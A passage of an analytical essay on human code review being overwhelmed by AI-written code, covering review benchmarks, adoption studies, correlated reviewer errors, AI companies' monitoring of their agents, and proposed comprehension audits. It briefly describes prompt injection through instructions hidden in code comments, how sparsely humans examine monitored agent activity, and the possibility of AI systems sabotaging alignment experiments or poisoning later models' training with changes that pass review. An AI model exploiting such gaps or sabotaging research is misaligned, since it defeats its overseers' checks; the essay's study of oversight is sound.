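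The paper contains no new data. Much of its evidence for the agents' ability comes from SWE-bench scores, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected roughly half of the patches that passed such tests. SWE-bench also tests whether agents can fix reported problems, which is different from noticing unreported ones. Monperrus has good evidence that people often review badly, but this doesn't show that agents review well. His claim that human review becomes a formality fits the company that He and colleagues studied better than the firms in the Harvard study, where reviewers put in more hours as the amount of code grew.

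### What happened where almost everyone used AI review

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and a survey of 2,590 more. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and they describe the large software company they studied as their own.

AI review was nearly universal there. In the survey, 82% had used AI to review code, and 93% had seen a review bot comment on a change they were reviewing. Most thought AI helped, with 78% reporting better-quality reviews and 68% reporting faster ones. Yet 56% said keeping up with the number of changes had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier.

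Newman and colleagues compared this difficulty with four measures of how much people used or saw AI review. None was associated with less difficulty, and developers who used AI for review reported slightly more. Overload may well have led them to use it, since one interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviewing could fill eight hours a day.

AI review could save time and still produce these results. Suppose it cuts the average review from 60 minutes to 45, while the number of changes rises from 40 a week to 60. Total review time rises from 40 hours a week to 45, so reviewers could correctly report that reviews are faster and that they are falling further behind. The researchers also had few people without AI review for comparison, because so many saw bot comments. To measure the effect, the company would have to give AI review to some teams and withhold it from others.

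The survey is also a reason to be wary of Monperrus's claim about knowledge. Of respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 62% said review now felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Agents could still write good explanations, but it isn't clear that anyone would read them.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained early AI reviewers, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors working with a model reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

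Newer benchmarks use changes from real projects. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents raise the same issues that human reviewers raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 584 pull requests that each introduced a known fault. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* has 1,800 tasks and counts a bug as caught if it appears among the agent's top five comments.

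| Benchmark | What the agent had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers raised | about 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | One known fault per change | about 33% for the best systems |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs that people found before the merge | 79.6% for the best agent |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Bugs that people found after the merge | 64.2% for the best agent |

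The scores vary so much partly because the benchmarks use different faults, models and rules for what counts as a match. For example, if an agent is scored on whether it repeats a human reviewer's remarks, it gets no credit for a different remark that is equally useful. The products also vary. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the faults in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, so a company shouldn't assume that its own tool performs as well as the best one.

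The 64.2% result is the most encouraging, because those bugs had got past whatever checks the projects used. AI review might have stopped many of them. But most of these projects are public, so a model may have seen some of the bugs or their fixes in training. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

The agents had weaknesses that more computing power alone might not fix. The best model ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and mostly read and searched in the rest. Agents also sometimes trusted a misleading description of the change. An attacker could exploit this trust by hiding instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence.

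False alarms make AI review more work than it looks. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, describes a trade-off in which agents either miss serious faults or produce many comments of little use. Longer instructions don't necessarily help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that asking a model to explain its decision and propose fixes can make it report errors in correct code.

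Suppose eight of the overloaded team's 80 weekly changes contain a bug, and an AI reviewer leaves five comments on every change. If it detects 64% of the bugs, the team gets 400 comments, and about five of the eight bugs are identified somewhere in them. At two minutes per comment, checking them all takes a person more than 13 hours, over a quarter of the team's review time. Some of the other comments will also be useful, but someone has to read them all to find out which.

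Evidence from daily use is less favourable than the best benchmark scores. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a study of 1.02 million pull requests, found that projects reached decisions faster when AI agents took part in review, but found no matching gain in review quality. The agents may not have caused the faster decisions, since projects may use them most on easy changes.

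### Why adoption doesn't measure correctness

Companies can count how often developers act on reviewers' suggestions, though not how many faults reviewers miss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) measures adoption across 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. A suggestion counted as adopted if a later edit in the same pull request moved the line closer to the suggested code and the project merged the result.

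AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, though, and people made only 25,673. Despite the low adoption rate for AI suggestions, developers therefore adopted about as many of them (14,600) as human ones (14,500). About five AI suggestions went unused for each one adopted.

Zhong and colleagues examined why developers didn't adopt 383 AI suggestions that had received a reply. Only 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, so the AI reviewer had probably found a real issue. The rest included suggestions that were unnecessary, that didn't suit the developer's taste or that the developer postponed. These proportions may not hold for all unused suggestions, because at least 85% of the conversations AI reviewers started received no reply.

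Developers can also adopt wrong suggestions. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said people had introduced problems by following AI comments that seemed sensible but made no sense. Social pressure also affects adoption, because a colleague can withhold approval until the author makes a change, whereas an author can usually ignore a bot. To compare correctness, researchers would need experts to judge the suggestions without knowing who made them.

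AI and human reviewers also left different kinds of comments. Over 95% of AI comments pointed out a defect or a possible improvement. People asked more questions, and 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand the change or the reasons for it. The most useful comment on the online shop's voucher change would have been a question about what happens to the unspent £20.

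### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A team that uses both AI and human reviewers hopes that each will catch what the other misses. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of faults and a person misses 40%. If their errors are independent, the person misses 40% of the faults that got past the AI reviewer, so both miss 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. But if the person misses everything that the AI reviewer missed, 30% get through, the same as with the AI reviewer alone.

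For anything in between, let *a* and *b* be the two miss rates and *r* the correlation between the misses, which is zero when they are independent. Then

*share that both miss = a × b + r × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))*

| Faults, out of 100 | Both miss | The person adds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (*r* = 0) | 12 | 18 |
| Partly shared errors (*r* = 0.4) | 21 | 9 |
| The person misses all that the AI reviewer misses (*r* = 0.8) | 30 | 0 |

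A person and an AI reviewer will both miss the voucher fault if neither has seen the terms of sale. The overlap in missed faults could be greater when the same model writes and reviews the code. If the model took "apply the voucher" to mean using it up, it is likely to make the same mistake when it reviews the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two such agents together would miss almost as many faults as one, unless they have a separate specification to check the code against. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, not a measured result.

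There is some indirect evidence that AI reviewers may miss the same bugs as the models that wrote the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when two models both answered wrongly in one set of four-option tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. But choosing the same wrong answer is different from overlooking the same bug. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), an older model was more inclined to accept its own solutions than those of another model.

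A second review by the same model can still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that findings from separate reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, measured as shared findings divided by all distinct findings. At that overlap, if two reviews each list ten problems, about seven appear on both lists and the second review adds about three. The differences between reviews also count against Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic.

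Many companies let agents check their own work. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*, describes a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, in which 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review and so gains if companies worry about self-review. For most respondents, self-review seems to be an extra check, since 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it.

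In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms, but someone also has to look at changes the tool passed to find the faults it missed.

### Deciding what people should read

Newman and colleagues asked developers which practices they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column divides the second figure by the first to account for some practices being less widely tried than others.

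| Practice | Used or seen | In top two | Top two, as a share of used or seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Submit only finished changes that build correctly | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |

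These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the practices caught more faults. Extra people and hours came low on the list, perhaps because developers prefer changes that are easier to judge, or because their companies added too few hours to matter.

*Smaller changes* don't reduce the total amount of code, but they let a reviewer spend an hour on 60 lines of payment code and a minute on 500 lines of renaming. A reviewer who gets both in one pull request may skim both. Splitting a change won't expose a fault outside it, such as the forgotten invoice page.

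*Demands on authors* move some of the work to the person who should understand the change best. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 66.5% of 239 practitioners wanted an AI-authored change to pass its tests before they reviewed it, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. An agent can produce passing tests and a clear description even when the author doesn't understand the change. Replies to reviewers' questions are harder to fake, though an author can have an agent write those too. For AI-authored changes from newcomers, 82.4% gave great weight to a professional response to early feedback, and only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile.

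Newman and colleagues recommend that code authors go through rounds of AI review before asking a colleague for one. In the earlier example, authors would then spend the 13 hours checking AI comments. They may have some hours to spare, since coding took less labour at the firms in the Harvard study. A reviewer could also ask the voucher function's author what happens to the unspent £20 before reading any code, and send the change back if the author doesn't know.

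*Risk tiers*, which Meta uses in RADAR, reserve human review for the changes that could do the most damage. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, database structure or shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, no matter who wrote them. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for human review, a human reviews that engineer's changes until their record improves.

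Some practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also wanted the evidence supplied with a change to match its risk. A database change would come with a plan for undoing it, for example, and a claimed speedup would come with measurements. Sorting changes by risk is hard, though. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed a closer look. The shop's free-delivery fix altered one comparison, so a team could easily have put it in the lowest tier.

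### Limiting what people submit

The problem is harder for open-source projects because anyone can send them a change. One practitioner in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposed a soft limit on how many AI-authored pull requests a contributor can have open at once, and another wanted no unsolicited pull requests at all.

According to the same paper, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of these, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects reject AI-generated contributions because of concerns about their origin, their quality or who would be responsible for them. Positions on human review also differ widely. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, require human review for every pull request,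 while the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code.

Restrictions can keep out contributors a project would want. Afroz and colleagues (also cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*) studied 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. These contributors' work may have got worse, or maintainers may have become less patient with strangers. Most of the practitioners preferred conditions to bans. If they suspected a newcomer of submitting careless AI output, 55.6% would ask the person to show that they understood the change, and only 12.6% would close a pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output.

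A company can cap submissions too. If the overloaded team accepted only the 32 changes a week that it can read carefully, it would have no backlog. It would also give up the other 48 changes each week, so the cap makes sense only if the harm they might do unread is greater than their value.

### Dividing 48 hours

Suppose the team instead merges all 80 changes and chooses which ones to read. In this invented example, one change in ten has a fault, and a careful review takes an hour and a half and catches half of the faults.

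| Risk | Changes a week | Cost of a fault | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | £10,000 | £500 |
| Medium | 30 | £1,000 | £50 |
| Low | 40 | £100 | £5 |

The last column is the chance of a fault, times the chance of catching it, times the cost of the fault. For a high-risk change, that is 0.1 × 0.5 × £10,000, or £500. A second reader who catches half of what the first one missed saves another £250, five times what the first review of a medium-risk change saves.

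| How the team spends its time | Hours | Expected saving per week |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 32 changes in order of arrival | 48 | £2,680 |
| Reads all high-risk changes, 20 medium and 2 low | 48 | £6,010 |
| Reads high-risk changes twice, plus 10 medium and 2 low | 48 | £8,010 |
| Reads every change once | 120 | £6,700 |

With these numbers, reading the riskiest changes twice works better than reading everything once, which would take two and a half times as many hours. But if the second reader finds nothing the first one missed, the saving falls to £5,510, and the team would have done better to read more medium-risk changes instead. So the second reader should know something the first doesn't, such as the rules for vouchers.

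The result also depends on some faults costing much more than others. If every fault cost the same, it wouldn't matter which 32 changes the team read. If two high-risk changes a week looked low-risk, the saving would fall from £8,010 to about £6,700, even after the team spent the freed hours on other changes.

The two low-risk reviews each week save almost nothing directly, but if the team picks them at random, they show whether the sorting works. If the team found no faults in 30 weeks, after 60 reviews, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of low-risk changes had one, or fewer than about 10% if its reviewers spot only half of the faults. Two reviews a week is a slow way to discover a bad sorting rule, so a team that has just introduced risk tiers should review more low-risk changes.

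In the best of these allocations, people read 22 of the 80 changes, so they may gradually lose track of the rest of the code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees was reluctant to let a review agent run unattended because reviewing was the main way to learn what was happening in the product. In the survey, 43% of developers agreed that review had become less useful for this, and 38% disagreed. Any loss of knowledge would also weaken the remaining reviews, since people who don't know the code make fewer useful comments. The team could direct some of its audits to code that nobody has read lately, but those audits would no longer be a random sample.

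## Why might this limit appear early, and does it reach the code that builds AI?

AI systems also draft contracts, news articles and research summaries, which people are supposed to check too. Software may have run short of human attention before these fields did, or the shortage may just be easier to see in software.

### Why software might come first

Researchers who study how people could supervise powerful AI have mostly asked how a person could check work she can't understand, a problem they call *scalable oversight*. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of work could overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. A reviewer who could understand any one change may still receive more changes than she can read.

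This limit is likely to appear early in software because AI is good at coding and programmers have adopted it quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. According to Anthropic, doing the work now takes almost no human time. Most software companies also already required a person to approve each change, so the new code had to wait in a queue, unlike work in a field without such a rule.

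Anthropic explains the result with Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. A developer who used to review for six hours a week, the average in the survey that Czerwonka and colleagues cite, would need 48 hours a week to read eight times as many lines at the same speed. Anthropic says human review has become "a new bottleneck" at the company, but it publishes no data on waiting times or review coverage to show how severe the bottleneck is.

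### First to bind, or first to be measured?

Tests and compilers don't catch every error, but they make software easier to check than most other work, which should delay a shortage of reviewers. If people are struggling to keep up with reviewing code, they may already be further behind in reviewing other kinds of work.

Other fields could reach the same limit without anyone knowing, because few of them keep such detailed records. A pull request shows when the author submitted it, who approved it and what they wrote. Suppose a law partner used to check ten contracts a week, and now signs 30 that her juniors drafted with AI, in the same number of hours. The firm's files would show her signatures but not how closely she read the contracts.

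To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the same three things in several fields that use AI heavily: how much work there is to check, how long people spend checking it, and how many planted errors they catch. If lawyers still read AI-drafted contracts as closely as they read contracts before AI, and catch as many errors, software reached the limit first. If lawyers were already reading just as hurriedly by the time code review slowed down, software was only the first field where anyone noticed the limit. Law firms that bill by the hour and journals that record when referees reply may already have some of the data.

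An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give some teams in each field extra reviewers and see whether those teams finish more work of the same quality. If they do, review was limiting their output.

The little evidence from outside code review suggests that similar limits appear in other work. Anthropic reports that its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. In computer security, one of its models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within weeks, and the hard part became repairing them fast enough. Neither example includes a measure of how overloaded people were. I think software is clearly an early case, but nobody has shown that it is the first.

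### How much of their own code AI developers leave to AI

AI developers will probably be among the first companies to reach the limit, because they have the newest models and use them heavily. Anthropic and Google have both published figures.

| Company | What it counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines merged into production code that it can attribute to Claude, its model | over 80% | May 2026 |
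| Google | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 75% | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 |

Anthropic says Claude's share of its code was in the low single digits before February 2025. It considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code and the other 20% includes code that other programs generated. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments.

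Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gives the company's figure in *Cloud Next ‘26* without defining "AI-generated". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the figure was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Both companies sell coding tools, so high figures are also good advertising. For comparison, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

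The 26% measures tasks, not lines of code. Anthropic rates its work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the AL4 share was below 1% in February, that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above by August, and that none was at AL5.

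An engineer who asks for one function at a time and checks each result might merge only AI-written lines without Claude ever "leading". So the 26% is a better measure than the 80% of how much people have stepped back, but it is less certain because Anthropic derived it from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

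Pichai has since moved away from citing the share of code that AI writes. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reported an interview in October 2026 in which he said that Google's engineers submitted 30% more changes in the four weeks after they got Argon, Google's newest coding system, while rollbacks fell by a third. If he meant the total number of rollbacks, the share of changes that Google rolled back roughly halved. That is encouraging, but four weeks is a short time, and many faults don't lead to a rollback, just as many didn't lead to a revert at He and colleagues' company.

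### Who reads that code

Pichai says engineers approve Google's AI-generated code. He gives no figures on review comments or time spent, so we can't tell whether engineers review the code carefully or just click to approve it.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged. In a test, Anthropic found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That would be useful, but the test doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, but it doesn't report what share of changes a person reads.

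Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that people read less code than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher said colleagues were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a way of working at Anthropic in which automatic reviews check the AI agents' output and people step in only for exceptions. These are individual remarks, and other teams may work differently.

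Anthropic says about 30,000 of its agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

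Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every 1 to 2 million of them through this system. This isn't a rate of code review, because the monitors check for dangerous behaviour and not for whether code is correct, but it shows how little of the agents' activity people could examine. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices.

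### When a fault reaches the next model

At the online shop, the voucher fault costs customers money until somebody fixes it. Some code at an AI company trains models, tests them for dangerous behaviour or monitors them while they work, and a fault in that code can have effects that remain after the code is gone.

Suppose an agent writes a script that runs 100 safety tests on a new model, and the script skips any test that times out. The model behaves dangerously in ten tests, but eight of those time out. The script therefore reports two failures in 92 tests, about 2%, when the true rate is 10%. The company starts using the model, which then helps write the scripts that test its successor.

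Restoring an older version of the script doesn't change the model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that if a flaw in the code affects a model, the company may never detect it, and has to retrain the model to fix it. The flaw also does harm before any public release, because AI companies use new models internally first.

The discussion so far assumes honest mistakes, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could also sabotage experiments on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, or poison the training of later models. The paper describes a possibility, not an actual incident. Changes that read well and pass their tests would suit a saboteur because reviewers tend to miss them.

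Much of the code at an AI company, such as the code for its website, is far more ordinary than the code that trains or monitors its models. Anthropic's 80% figure covers all merged production code, so it doesn't show how much of the training or monitoring code Claude wrote. A company could have people read every change to its safety tests and leave the website to automatic review. The figures published by Anthropic and Google don't show whether either company does this.

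### Human review in public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining review in public code, since they couldn't examine the companies' private code. They collected pull requests from 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects. They compared January to March 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only merges, reviews and comments within eight weeks of submission, so that older and recent pull requests had equal time to attract a review.

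They identified AI-authored pull requests by the traces that coding agents leave. Some agents add a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" to each commit. Others submit work from their own accounts, or prepare changes in branches (separate copies of the code) whose names begin with `codex/` or `copilot/`. From April to June 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace, compared with none in early 2024.

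The true share is probably much higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some ways of merging erase the traces that others leave. Hidden AI use would also make any difference between the review rates of human-written and AI-written changes look smaller. Suppose people review 82% of human-written changes and 70% of AI-written ones, but a third of the changes without a trace are really AI-written. The review rate for changes without a trace would then be 78%, and the gap would appear to be 8 points instead of 12.

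Bodkin and colleagues counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. They put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. They call these people "fleet operators", but define them only by volume and don't establish that they ran AI agents. The percentages below come from the paper's monthly tables.

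| Merged pull requests | Reviewed, January–March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 78% | 79% |
| Trace of AI | – | 71% |
| The 42 high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
| All | 76% | 68% |
| All except the high-volume accounts | 78% | 77% |

People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for pull requests with a trace was lower every month, by 1.4 to 17.9 percentage points (median 8.1).

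That gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues average the projects' rates and give more weight to projects with more regular contributors. In June 2026, the rates were then 78.2% without a trace and 78.1% with one. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Large project | Small project | Both, counting every pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular contributors | 40 | 4 | |
| AI pull requests reviewed | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 65% |
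| Other pull requests reviewed | 720 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 77% |

Neither project treats AI-written changes differently, but their combined review rates differ by 12 points because half of the AI pull requests come from the project that reviews less. Weighted by contributors, both rates are about 77%. The 8.1-point difference may therefore reflect where people use agents most, rather than how reviewers respond to AI-written code. However, the weighted estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points. The unweighted rates are the relevant ones for measuring how much AI-written code goes unread.

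The fall in overall coverage, from 76% to 68%, comes almost entirely from the high-volume accounts. Their coverage dropped below 30% in February 2026 and kept falling, while their share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. But their coverage was already near 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, it was still 44% in June 2026, so much of the drop comes from repositories that were new or newly active. Prolific people starting projects where nobody else reviews may explain the drop better than reviewers giving up.

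Comments changed more. In early 2024, people left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate was 54% lower for changes without a trace of AI and 64% lower for changes with one. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention. However, the average reviewed pull request also grew, from about 370 lines to about 600 without a trace and 770 with one. By my calculation from the same tables, comments per reviewed pull request fell from about 1.45 to 1.1, or roughly 24%, in both groups. Some of the extra lines may be generated files that need no comment, so attention probably fell less than the per-line rate did.

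Private repositories may be quite different from public ones. An AI company can require approval for every change, or replace human review with an automatic reviewer that it doesn't offer to anyone else. Its employees may also have less reason to hide their use of AI than contributors to public projects do. The study is therefore better evidence about public AI projects than about the code that trains and tests the leading models.

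### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies check whether their staff still understand the work. In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor picks one contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains models. The contribution may span hundreds of commits and many pull requests. The auditor studies it without telling the team, then calls the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. They have to explain what they built, why, and how it could fail, without using AI to produce the answers.

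At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. The team can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for the result. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

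In one of the paper's fictional examples, a program ranks trained models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well. When an auditor asks about training runs that stop early, the lead says the program excludes them. But the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although a person had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed.

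Audits only need a sample to detect a widespread problem. If a share *p* of contributions would fail and auditors pick *n* at random,

*chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If nobody understands the work in 10% of cases, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one such case. If auditors recognise only half of these cases, they need 45 audits for the same chance. The prospect of an audit might also make people read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more thoroughly.

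This is still only a proposal. It describes its grading rules as immature and suggests a three-month trial at one company, with 22 audits, two full-time auditors and no binding consequences. The trial would take an estimated 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 per audit, and 150 hours of the staff's. One goal is for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps in understanding, the trial couldn't show whether the staff understood everything or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

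The proposal also depends on auditors who are expert enough to question the staff and independent enough to fail them. Few organisations have that expertise, and most rely on the companies for access. Companies might also be tempted to weaken the rules to keep up with competitors.

Even a good audit wouldn't show that the code is right. In another of the paper's examples, an engineer dismisses an odd test result for a poor reason, but his team passes because he can explain what he did. At the online shop, an auditor might ask what happens to the unspent £20, and a developer who understood her code could correctly answer that the voucher is used up. She would pass even though the shop was breaking its own terms of sale.
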